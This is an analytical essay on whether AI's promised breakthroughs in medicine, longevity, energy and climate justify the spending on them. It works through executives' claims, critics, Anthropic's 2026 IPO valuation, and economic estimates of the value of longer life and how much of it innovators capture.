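# Does the promise of AI in medicine, ageing, farming, climate and energy justify the hype and the investment?

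## What is promised, and what would count as justified

Artificial intelligence (AI) loosely means software that does work people once thought only a person could do. Most of today's AI learns to do this from very large amounts of data. Three of the best-known developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. People pay for these systems mainly to write software, draft and search documents, and answer questions. The companies' leaders also promise much larger benefits. They expect AI to cure diseases, lengthen life, raise harvests, find clean energy and help stabilise the climate, and they give these expectations as part of the reason for spending so much on AI now. Because investors are spending now for benefits that may come later, it matters exactly what is promised and how anyone could tell whether it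 was worth the money.

### The promise in its makers' words

The fullest statement of the promise is *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. The results he lists include a fall of 95% or more in both cancer cases and deaths, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He argues that a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that most of them are tools, such as CRISPR gene editing. He thinks that far more talent would produce such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and that AI can supply the talent.

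His forecast period starts only when "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. He also wrote that any such forecast must "consist of guesses".

Amodei was less cautious by November 2026, when Anthropic was marketing its shares to the public for the first time. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, quotes him from the company's video for investors as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". In his earlier essay, he had expected some rare cancers to persist, warned that existing Alzheimer's damage might be very hard to reverse, and listed heart disease under "improved treatment". He had also written that he seldom talked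 about AI's benefits because it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or praising what you have a stake in, as he did in the investor video.

The letter from Anthropic's seven founders to the same investors is more guarded. Anthropic's offering page quotes the letter's central sentence, that AI, "if managed well", could speed up science, raise economic growth and "bring cures for major diseases within reach". Anthropic therefore told investors in the same share sale both that cures could come within reach and that four of the most common afflictions would be gone by the mid-2030s. A buyer could reasonably ask which of these claims the share price is based on.

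Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, extended the promise to energy and climate. In an April 2025 interview, TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he looked ten or more years ahead to "potentially curing maybe all diseases with AI" and to AI helping with fusion, batteries and superconductors. He doubted that countries would act together quickly enough on climate change, and saw no solution except more technology, some of it developed with AI. In February 2026 he told Fortune (2026) to expect a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, which was no closer than he had predicted ten months earlier.

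Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that "we can now imagine a world where we cure all diseases", and that faster science may matter more than every other effect of AI. His essay is the most useful of these statements on the money because it gives an argument for continued investment. He makes three claims. First, a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources put into it, so each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the cost, say by ten. Second, the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Third, the social and economic value of each further step grows faster than exponentially. From the third he concludes that OpenAI can "see no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

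The conclusion depends on how the first and third observations combine. Suppose each step of intelligence takes ten times the spending, from $1 billion to $10 billion to $100 billion. If the value of the result goes from $1 billion to $5 billion to $25 billion, it is growing exponentially, but the spending still loses more money at every step. For the steps to pay, value must rise more than tenfold each time. Growth faster than exponential would eventually reach that rate, since the multiple itself keeps rising, but Altman offers no measurement of it in the essay. He also refers to "socioeconomic value", which covers what everybody gains, while OpenAI's investors get back only what OpenAI can charge for.

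### What the critics say

The medical objection is the simplest. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, replied to Amodei that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible. Constantin reports that doctors and a biotechnology executive also objected.

Other critics care less about when the promise will be met than about its effects in the meantime. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a University of Michigan policy brief for public agencies, argues that many statements about what AI products can do actually describe what their makers expect later products to do. For example, Altman reports in *The Gentle Singularity* that scientists have told him AI has already made them two or three times as productive, and within a few sentences he imagines doing ten years of research in a year, or a month. The first claim is hearsay about the present,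 which a survey or an experiment could check. The second is a supposition, and it seems somewhat more credible because it follows the first. Coyne's evidence is weaker than her claim requires. She does not count how often companies do this, and the failures she lists come mostly from tools that score people for jobs, loans or criminal sentences, which reveal little about a language model used in a laboratory.

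*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of why such promises last. Ordinary hype fades when a product comes out and disappoints. "Deep hype" is about a transformation of civilisation at some vague later time, which makes the promise "nearly impossible to verify in the present", so attention and investment can continue through repeated disappointments. A technology with a broad, vague purpose also survives failure better than one with a narrow purpose, because its promoters can always point to another use. The paper describes this mechanism well, but it is theoretical and builds on the statements of industry leaders, so it cannot show that a given promise is false. Some promises are also less vague than the theory requires. For example, "less than a decade", said in November 2026, can be checked by November 2036.

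*Understanding the LLM Bubble*, published in the US policy journal American Affairs in February 2026, makes the financial version of the case. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) It argues that trillions of dollars of investment can pay off only if the industry achieves superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, by about 2028. The essayist thinks it will not, so the talk of curing cancer and solving the climate crisis looks like a sales story, with early investors hoping to sell their shares to the public before the story fails. The essay draws a comparison with Uber, the taxi-hailing company, which reached an enormous valuation after years of heavy losses.

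This argument assumed that language models were barely improving and that customers would never pay enough to cover the costs, and part of it no longer holds. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn*, reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for European policymakers, had already argued against the sceptics that the internet boom of the 1990s ran largely on expectation, whereas the large AI providers have real revenue and more demand than they can serve. One profitable quarter does not repay years of investment, but it does show that people will buy the product.

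The critics' remaining claim, that investors value AI for what it will do, has support from people who don't share their pessimism. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus by a writer who considers Anthropic profitable, describes the core of its business plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes the company's own warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. That is a bet on a future ability, but the price of any fast-growing company is mostly a bet on the future. It is harder to tell which future investors expect. They may expect AI to do much more of the work that customers already pay for, or they may expect it to produce cures, and evidence for the first is little evidence for the second.

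### Terms that people often run together

*General-purpose AI* here means models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which handle many kinds of task through language, code and images. A *specialised scientific model* learns from one kind of scientific data to make one kind of prediction, such as the shape of a protein or tomorrow's weather. AI's most celebrated scientific success, Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold, is a specialised model, and its creators won a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. Amodei cites AlphaFold as proof that his vision is possible, but concedes that it is a "narrow tool in a narrow domain". Most of the disputed investment goes to general-purpose models, so AlphaFold's record cannot justify that spending by itself. Justifying it would also require evidence that general-purpose models achieve comparable results or make specialised models easier to build.

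*Present use* is what people do with AI tools, and pay for, today. *Promised value* is the benefit they expect from breakthroughs that have not happened yet. Anthropic's letter contains both. Its claim that Claude cuts the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes" concerns present use, while the cures it describes are promised value. Some cases combine the two. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes the founders on a molecular machine that has already been found with Claude and might one day become a gene-editing tool. Mion (2026) reported that finding in September 2026 under the headline *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. *Hype* is a claim that goes beyond the evidence for it, so a claim can be hype in 2026 and turn out true in 2036.

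An investment also has two returns. The *private return* is what it earns for the people who made it, and the *social return* is what it yields to everyone, including them. The difference consists of externalities, the gains and harms that fall on people outside the deal. In the letter Turner quotes, Anthropic's founders write that AI has "unusually large externalities, both positive and negative", and that managing them is partly "in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh other interests besides profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits it to balancing its stockholders' money against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that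 the same document has little about the risks to everybody else. Benefits can also go to people outside the firm. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of what research and development in general adds to the economy never reaches the profits of the firm that did it.

*Overinvestment* means spending beyond the point where one more dollar yields society a dollar of benefit. A *bubble* is a price above what an asset's expected future earnings can support. Either can occur without the other. A country could build too many data centres while their owners' shares trade at a fair price, or traders could overprice the shares of a company that builds almost nothing. American Affairs separates the two and argues that AI has both, but it judges the spending by whether the companies can repay their investors. By that test, a project that greatly benefited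 the public but bankrupted its backers would count as a waste. Most of the spending in question is *capital expenditure*, which buys things that last for years, here mainly chips, buildings and power equipment.

Another term, *general-purpose technology*, is easily confused with general-purpose AI. Economists use the term for an invention that spreads into most industries, keeps improving for decades, and leads its users to invent things and reorganise their work around it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Whether AI belongs with them depends on its effects across the whole economy over a long period, so one impressive model cannot settle the question. Altman compares AI to the transistor, the tiny switch inside every chip. He remarks that people seldom think about transistor companies and that the gains have spread very widely. That comparison is more encouraging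 for the public than for someone about to buy shares in an AI company.

### Three tests

"Is it justified?" can mean three things, and much of the quarrel between enthusiasts and critics comes from answering different ones.

Nobody can check in 2026 whether cancer will be gone in 2036, but we can check whether the evidence of progress so far matches the claim. If AI is speeding up the search for cures, drugs found with its help should be doing well in randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to receive a treatment or not, so that researchers can attribute any difference to the treatment. Coyne advises agencies to ask whether anyone independent of the seller has measured the product, and the same advice applies to promises about medicine.

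The investment would count as justified if its expected benefit to society exceeded its cost. Even a one-in-ten chance of an enormous benefit can be worth a large cost. Only the benefit that AI adds should count. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year for decades. Ten more years at that pace would lower them by roughly 18% with no new help from AI, so AI should get credit only for reductions beyond that. The calculation should also include harms and the good the money could have done elsewhere.

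Whether the investors will be repaid depends only on the income that reaches the company, the price they paid and how long they wait. Some figures may be misleading on this question. *Run-rate revenue*, for instance, is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and it leaves out costs.

The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A company raises $10 billion and spends it on AI that it says will cure a certain cancer. The AI finds no cure, but it does find a drug that gives 50,000 patients a year one more year of good health. At an illustrative value of $100,000 per healthy year, the benefit is $5 billion a year, or $50 billion over ten years. Trials and manufacturing cost $15 billion. The drug company that ran the trials keeps most of the sales and pays the AI company $3 billion. The AI company's claim was false, society is $25 billion better off after all costs, and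 the investors have lost $7 billion.

Now suppose the AI finds nothing in medicine, but the company sells it to programmers and makes $20 billion after running costs. The claim is still false, though the investors have doubled their money. Whether society benefited overall depends on what the programmers built.

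## How promised breakthroughs enter the price of AI companies

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. This makes its listing the easiest case for examining whether investors in AI companies are paying for more of the work AI does today or for future cures. OpenAI has also filed for a listing, but confidentially.

### Turning later money into a price today

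The standard tool is discounted cash flow. An analyst estimates the cash a company will have left each year after its costs and investments, shrinks each year's figure to allow for the wait and the risk, and adds up the results. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write the value today as:

V₀ = FCF₁/(1+r) + FCF₂/(1+r)² + … + FCFₙ/(1+r)ⁿ + TV/(1+r)ⁿ

FCF is free cash flow, the cash left over each year, r is the yearly return investors require, and n is the last year in the forecast. TV, the terminal value, is what the company would be worth at that point. At a required return of 10%, $100 due next year is worth $91 today, $100 due in ten years is worth $39, and $100 due in thirty years is worth less than $6. A young company makes most of its money late, so most of its estimated value comes from the terminal value, which depends on the years that forecasters know least about.

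A breakthrough fits this formula badly because it either happens or it doesn't. It is clearer to value it separately:

V₀ = value of the existing business + p × B/(1+r)ᵏ

Here p is the probability of the breakthrough, B is what it would be worth to the company on arrival, and k is the number of years until then. A 10% chance that AI produces a breakthrough worth $1 trillion to the company in ten years would add $39 billion to the company's value today, which is less than 3% of a $1.4 trillion price. At the same odds and wait, the breakthrough would have to be worth about $18 trillion to the company to account for half the price. B includes only the company's own return, so the value of longer life counts only as far as people pay the company for it.

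This sum assumes that the company commits all its money at the start, which research seldom requires. In his course notes, Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, treats an asset whose payoff depends on some event as an option. Suppose $1 billion of research will show whether a drug idea is good, and developing the drug would cost another $20 billion. The idea has a one-in-ten chance of being good, in which case the drug would pay $100 billion. Otherwise it would pay $5 billion. A company that must commit the full $21 billion at the start can expect to get back $14.5 billion on average, so it should refuse. A company that can stop after the research risks $1 billion for a one-in-ten chance of an $80 billion gain, so it should accept.

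The value comes from the right to stop, so it depends on how much of its spending an AI company can stop. Anthropic can drop a drug project cheaply, but its contracts for computing power, worth $895.4 billion, are harder to drop (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Some of them require the company to pay for capacity even if it does not use it (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

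### Anthropic's price, worked through

Anthropic (2026) reports that the public bought 1.13 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Several of them sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, so they had a reason to buy that ordinary investors lack, because part of the money will come back to them as sales.

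The Milwaukee Sun put the resulting valuation above $1.4 trillion, and run-rate revenue at about $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month. The valuation depends on which shares are counted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) lists 13.09 billion shares outstanding, which are worth $1.09 trillion at $83 each. Including options and shares promised to staff raises that to about $1.32 trillion, and Anthropic then sold about 300 million more shares than the filing had planned. The larger figure is more sensible for a buyer because most of those options and promised shares will become actual shares.

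How much would Anthropic have to sell to deserve $1.4 trillion? Suppose investors want 10% a year for five years and receive no dividends. The company must then be worth $1.4 trillion × 1.1⁵, or about $2.25 trillion, in late 2031. If buyers at that time pay $20 for each dollar of yearly profit, profit must be $113 billion. If the company keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, revenue must be about $450 billion. That is 5.6 times the October run-rate, or growth of 41% a year. Each assumption is open to argument, and some matter more than others:

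| What changes | Revenue needed | Multiple of $81 billion | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (10% return, 25% margin, 20 times profit, five years) | $451 billion | 5.6 | 41% |
| Investors require 15% | $563 billion | 7.0 | 47% |
| Profit margin of 15% | $752 billion | 9.3 | 56% |
| Profit margin of 35% | $322 billion | 4.0 | 32% |
| Price of 15 times profit | $601 billion | 7.4 | 49% |
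| Price of 30 times profit | $301 billion | 3.7 | 30% |
| Margin of 15% and price of 15 times profit | $1,002 billion | 12.4 | 65% |
| Ten years instead of five | $726 billion | 9.0 | 25% |

Growth of 41% a year is well below Anthropic's recent pace, though that pace is slowing. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, shows revenue rising 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, after rising 144% the quarter before. The 41% also starts from run-rate revenue, which is higher than four times the third quarter's actual revenue. Starting from that lower figure, $68 billion, the required growth is 46% a year. Rivals can also force prices down. ION Analytics describes a price war in which Anthropic would miss its projection of $200 billion in revenue for 2028, but the path in the worked example needs only about $160 billion by late 2028, which leaves some room for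 a shortfall.

The margin is the shakier assumption. After its first operating profit, in the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17 billion. Revenue per dollar spent on computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72, largely because the company rented $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Most of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months came from the rising value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares, not from operating losses. PitchBook (2026) reached a similar view of an earlier price, $965 billion. It calculated that this price required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, and that fair value would fall by 70% or more if gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct costs of serving customers, dropped below 35%.

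None of this requires a cure or an energy breakthrough. Anthropic would collect $450 billion in revenue if employers paid it $10,000 a year for each of 45 million workers. That is more than Nvidia's chip sales at their early 2026 pace, but investors who expect it are betting on office work. A medical royalty of $2 billion a year would be a great success for any software company, but it would supply less than 2% of the $113 billion profit. To justify the price, AI must be able to do far more paid work than it does now, and Anthropic must be able to keep charging for it while competitors sell something similar.

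Valuations of Anthropic also depend on forecasts of its sales. 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives Damodaran's estimate of the company's fair value as $1.48 trillion. He assumes revenue near $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of about 27%. In his model, the value depends on the size of the market for AI products and Anthropic's share of it. His range for 2036 revenue runs from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) tests the $2 trillion price that some expected in October. In its calculations, a buyer's return over the decade depends largely on next year's software sales. If revenue that year is about $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than a US government bond pays. If it is $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9%.

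### What customers pay for now

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Sacra divides this into $26.3 billion (79%) from customers who pay by usage and $6.9 billion (21%) from subscriptions. Over the previous twelve months, 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 supplied 74% of revenue.

Those figures don't show what customers are paying for, but programming is clearly the biggest driver. The Milwaukee Sun attributes most of the company's 2026 growth to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. InterCapital, an investment site, put that product's annualised revenue at $2.5 billion in February, and credited Claude with 42% to 54% of the coding work that businesses give to AI, against about 21% for OpenAI. Total revenue from programming is higher than Claude Code's sales, since other firms also build Claude into their programming tools and pay for its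 use.

Sacra finds no separately disclosed, commercially significant revenue from science, and Anthropic's research workbench is still a test version. One of Anthropic's showpiece projects suggests why science brings in so little. In September about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system whose function researchers are still investigating. They used 210 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. Even at the highest rate Sacra lists, $50 per million, the run would cost $10,500. Anthropic would have to sell some 43 million such runs a year to reach $450 billion. To grow rich from discoveries, an AI company will need a stake in them, because selling the computation brings in very little.

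OpenAI depends more on the general public. Sacra reports that ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users in August 2026 and that OpenAI was testing advertising in the free and cheap versions, alongside subscriptions and a rival coding tool. Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, but Google also builds Gemini into search, office software and phones, so part of its return on AI comes from protecting businesses that already made money. Its parent company's share price covers all of these businesses together, so it is a poor guide to Gemini's value. For OpenAI and Anthropic, Sacra gives no revenue breakdown, and INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch* gives only totals. It puts OpenAI at $852 billion in February, 34 times its run-rate revenue of about $25 billion, and Anthropic at 20.5 times in May. By its listing, Anthropic had fallen to about 17 times. Its revenue had grown faster than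 its price, the reverse of what one would expect if investors were getting carried away by distant promises.

Critics are right that most of Anthropic's $1.4 trillion price is for things that have not happened yet. If its revenue stayed at $81 billion a year for ever and it achieved a 25% margin, which it has not yet reached, it would make about $20 billion a year. At a 10% return, that permanent income is worth roughly $200 billion, or one seventh of the price. But the rest could come from more coding, more document work and more customers, and nothing in the accounts indicates that investors need anything else, such as medical breakthroughs, to justify the price.

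Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was telling investors its potential market was $30 trillion. Fred Hickey, a newsletter writer, called this absurd and noted that the whole US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic also sells abroad, but his suspicion is reasonable because almost any price looks small next to a market that size. A price of $450 billion is only 1.5% of it.

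### Why a high price does not prove a bubble

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi found in studying the internet boom that uncertainty about a company's growth can raise its price, because growth compounds. A company certain to grow 20% a year for ten years ends up 6.2 times its original size. A company with even odds of growing 40% a year or not at all over the same period also has an average growth rate of 20%, but it ends up either 28.9 times as large or no larger, which averages about 15 times. A buyer who spreads money over many such uncertain companies can sensibly pay more than twice as much for each as for the certain one.

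Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model, which Wang and Chen draw on, also explains how prices can later collapse even if investors acted rationally. While a technology is small, investors can spread the risk of its failure across their other holdings. If it succeeds and the whole economy comes to depend on it, that risk affects everybody's savings. Investors then demand a higher return for carrying it, and the pioneers' shares fall even though the technology worked. The rise and fall look like a bubble in hindsight, but nobody could have predicted the fall. Pástor and Veronesi found this pattern in American railway shares before the Civil War and in internet shares around 2000. One AI company is already worth over a trillion dollars, so AI's failure may no longer be a small risk. The model also assumes that investors judge the average outcome correctly, so it can't be used as evidence that AI investors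 do.

Wang and Chen write a price as P = F + B. F is the fundamental value, which analysts estimate by discounting expected cash flows, and B is the bubble, the extra people pay only because they expect to resell for more. Nobody can observe F. Damodaran's estimate makes Anthropic slightly cheap at $1.4 trillion. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, reports that the research firm New Constructs thinks the company may be worth $144 billion, which would make the same price almost ten times too high. Anyone who calls a price wrong is therefore assuming that some forecast is right. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, declines to forecast the company's cash flows at all, because he argues that for a company this young the inputs "matter far more than the mathematics".

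Investors may not be doing these sums. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, expected them to price Anthropic on figures such as run-rate revenue instead of estimating what the company is worth. Bankers set such prices by looking at comparable companies. A report carried by Euronext compares Anthropic with Palantir, at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and with SpaceX and Cloudflare, both at 41.6 times. Anthropic's 17 times run-rate revenue looks low beside those multiples. But if investors are overpaying for Palantir, a banker who uses it as a benchmark repeats their mistake.

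The first day of trading shows how loosely such methods pin down a price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company above $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). In the worked example, a buyer at $83 needs growth of 41% a year, a buyer at $97 needs 45%, and a buyer at $111.50 needs 50%. Nobody knows Anthropic's growth over five years to within nine points, so swings of this size should be expected even when buyers are rational. Wang and Chen look for a combination of a widening gap between price and estimated value, explosive price rises, extreme sentiment and weak sales, but Anthropic's sales are not weak.

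### How likely are the promises?

The probability p is the hardest input to set, and investors cannot work it out from the share price. A 10% chance of $1 trillion adds as much to the price as a 1% chance of $10 trillion, so two buyers can pay $83 with quite different beliefs about cures.

For an investor in an AI company, the promise of curing Alzheimer's pays off only if the cure arrives in time, AI deserves much of the credit, the AI is that company's, and the company gets paid. If someone puts those chances at 30%, 50%, 30% and 50%, each assuming the ones before it, the combined chance is about 2%. Applying this method to one disease at a time can be too pessimistic, because an AI able to cure one disease would probably help with others. A company might therefore be paid for several breakthroughs or for none.

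The largest count of past AI promises is in 虎嗅's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies on a Chinese business site. It lists 239 public predictions about AI that named a target year, beginning with a 1958 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which took 39. The study counts 13 promises kept on time, or "about 10%". That is the share of the 124 promises with a reported outcome: 13 kept on time, 5 kept late, 17 partly kept and 89 unkept. The share of all 239 is about 5%, but the other 115 presumably had dates still to come.

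Driverless cars account for 95 of the 239 promises on the list. Elon Musk alone made 78, mostly about self-driving cars and robots, and kept 5 on time. Many of his are probably one promise that he renewed as each date passed, so they shouldn't count as 78 separate tests. Still, driverless cars do not seem to explain the poor record, since companies kept 6 of those 95 promises (6%) and, by the compilers' totals, at most 12 of the other 144 (8%). Driverless cars may be a fairer comparison for medicine than chatbots are, because companies have to show that a car, like a drug, is safe in the physical world before they can sell it widely.

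One in ten is a reasonable first guess at the chance that a dated promise about AI will be kept in full and on time, and good evidence should change that estimate. There is some reason to start higher, because the record improves to 35 out of 124, or 28%, if late and partial successes count. Partial successes can be profitable, since a drug that slows a disease can earn a great deal without curing it.

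Delay can destroy almost as much value as failure. Of the 89 unkept promises, the median one has already taken 3.7 times as long as the promiser allowed. Suppose a cure is certain to come and will be worth $1 trillion to its owner when it does. It is worth $386 billion today if it arrives in ten years, as promised, but $29 billion if it takes 37. An investor who was right about the cure but wrong about the date would have overpaid thirteenfold. The compilers point out that optimistic timetables also attract money that much research would not otherwise get.

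## What a breakthrough would be worth, and who would be paid for it

A company's share price depends on what a breakthrough would earn the company. Economists who study medicine usually start with its value to everyone, which is much larger.

### Putting a price on longer life

Extra years of life have no market price, so economists infer their value from the money people accept for taking small risks. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) illustrates the calculation with workers who want $500 more a year to take a job that raises their yearly chance of a fatal accident by 1 in 10,000. Among 10,000 such workers, one more will die each year on average, and together they receive $5 million for bearing that risk. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life, though it is not what a person would accept in exchange for certain death. The paper uses $6.3 million,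 the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure at the time.

To value a few more years of life, they spread that total over the years a person can expect to live:

value of life at age a = sum, over all later ages t, of v(t) × S(t, a)

Here v(t) is the value of the year lived at age t, and S(t, a) is the chance of surviving from age a to age t, discounted for the years in between. A medical advance raises S, and the resulting increase in the sum is what people should be willing to pay for it.

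Murphy and Topel value a year of life at $373,000 for a 50-year-old man who earns $60,000. They count his free time at his hourly wage, which brings his "full income" to $120,000, then add $253,000 for the enjoyment he gets beyond what he pays for it. The $253,000 depends on assumptions about how willing people are to shift spending between years. Other assumptions in the same table give totals from $169,000 to $731,000.

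By this method, the fall in US death rates between 1970 and 2000 was worth $95 trillion, or about $3.2 trillion a year. Higher medical spending offset 36% of that gain. A permanent 1% cut in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion, and a cure about $50 trillion. Cancer death rates already fall by about 2% a year, so staying six months ahead of that trend would be worth about as much as the 1% cut. Murphy and Topel conclude that a $100 billion "war on cancer" would break even if it had a one-in-five chance of achieving the 1% cut and otherwise had no effect.

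They also warn, as enthusiasts tend not to, that in the 1990s the gains from longer life for women in every age group except newborns were worth less than the increase in spending on their care. Better quality of life, which the calculation omits, may have made up the difference, but a treatment can add years and still cost more than those years are worth.

*The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) applies a similar model to slower ageing. Slower ageing is worth more than a cure for one disease, because somebody saved from cancer at 75 may soon die of heart disease, whereas slower ageing delays both. It also makes the added years healthier. A 40-year-old would pay $334,000 for an extra year gained through slower ageing, compared with about $200,000 to $232,000 for one gained only by dying later.

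For the whole United States, Scott and colleagues value slower ageing that adds one year to life expectancy at $37.6 trillion. Of this, $29.7 trillion goes to people alive in 2017 and $7.9 trillion to people not yet born. They set the value of a statistical life at $11.5 million, and halving it would roughly halve the result. The total also seems inconsistent with their figures for individuals, which run from $179,000 at birth to $380,000 at age 80. Multiplied by the US population, those figures come to roughly $100 trillion, and the article does not explain the gap. The $38 trillion is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate of what slower ageing would be worth, and whether any treatment slows human ageing is a separate question.

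### Why innovators keep so little

Suppose a firm invents a process that cuts the cost of making a product from $10 to $6. While its patent lasts, the firm can charge just under $10 and keep almost $4 on each item. Once the patent expires, or a rival finds another way to do the same thing, competition pushes the price towards $6. Buyers then save close to $4 on each item for as long as anyone uses the process.

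Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, found that producers kept a minuscule fraction of the gains from new technology in the US economy outside farming from 1948 to 2001. His 2004 version of the study put it at about 2%. The alchemist of the title expects to grow rich by making gold and forgets that plentiful gold would be cheap. Nordhaus blames this mistake for the 1990s bubble in internet-era shares. The same reasoning applies to AI. If four companies' models can all find the same kind of drug, none of the companies can charge much for finding it.

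Drug makers capture more than 2% of the value of their inventions because patents protect medicines more firmly than most other inventions, but how much more is disputed. *What Proportion of the Total Value Generated by New Drugs Accrues to Manufacturers?*, a 2025 review by Campbell, Wagner and colleagues, found an average share of 16.9% across 15 studies. The average rose to 42.8% when the review included estimates that also allow for the limits of health budgets. Two of the reviewers work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry body. The reviewers argue that such studies overstate the companies' share because they leave out many benefits to society.

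Much of the disagreement comes from the value placed on a year of health. Hult and Philipson, in *The Value of Medical Innovation Versus Industry Rewards*, used more than 9,000 cost-effectiveness results to calculate the share of a drug's value that goes to its maker. For the median drug, that share is about 18% if a healthy year is valued at $150,000 and about 6% if it is valued at $450,000. The maker receives the same money in both cases, but the higher valuation makes the estimated benefit larger.

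The 6% is the better drug maker's share to apply to the $38 trillion, because Scott and colleagues put a high value on life. Their $11.5 million for an average working-age adult, spread over some 35 remaining years, is about $330,000 a year, and more after discounting. Combining that value with the 17% from another study would use a generous figure twice, once for the benefit and once for the drug maker's share.

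Covid-19 vaccines show how small a share of a breakthrough's value its makers can receive. Philipson, Fendrick and colleagues (2025), in *COVID-19 Biopharmaceutical Innovation and Industry Appropriation*, estimate that the vaccines were worth $2.3 trillion to $12.5 trillion to the United States, depending on how many deaths and how much lost output they prevented. The makers' sales came to between 0.2% and 2.6% of that. Sales overstate earnings, so the true share was lower still. Regeneron, which sold a Covid treatment, helped to fund the authors, and a low figure helps a drug company in arguments over prices. Still, the vaccine sales they use, $25.6 billion or $56.7 billion depending on the source, are a small fraction of any plausible value of ending the pandemic sooner.

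The innovator's share of a drug's value also falls when the patent expires. One study that Philipson and colleagues review found that a drug's makers took 20% to 43% of its value while the patent ran and 1% afterwards. The problem would be severe for a treatment for ageing, since a 30-year-old who took it would get most of the benefit some fifty years later, long after the patent had expired. Scott and colleagues give the example of metformin, an old diabetes drug that any generic manufacturer can make. If trials proved that it slows ageing, the gain could be enormous, but almost nobody would make money from it.

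### An 8% chance against $3 trillion

For comparison, by the end of October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion, mostly for data centres, according to a Bloomberg count reported in 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is future rent and $1.9 trillion is other purchases. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley also counted roughly $3 trillion for seven companies, on top of $770 billion of debts and leases already on their balance sheets.

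The $3 trillion of spending is 8% of $37.6 trillion. If it raised the chance of the extra year of life by eight percentage points, Americans would on average get their money's worth, even if AI did nothing else. This result depends heavily on how the gain arrives, so the table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption about the extra year | Value | Chance needed to cover $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
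| Slower ageing starts at once, thanks to AI | $37.6 trillion | 8% |
| Treatment costs use up 36% of the value, as medical spending did in 1970–2000 | $23.9 trillion | 13% |
| The effect builds up gradually | $12.7 trillion | 24% |
| It would have come anyway, and AI brings it forward ten years | $6.8 trillion | 44% |
| It would have come anyway, and AI brings it forward five years | $3.5 trillion | 85% |
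| Scott and colleagues' individual values, added up | about $100 trillion | 3% |

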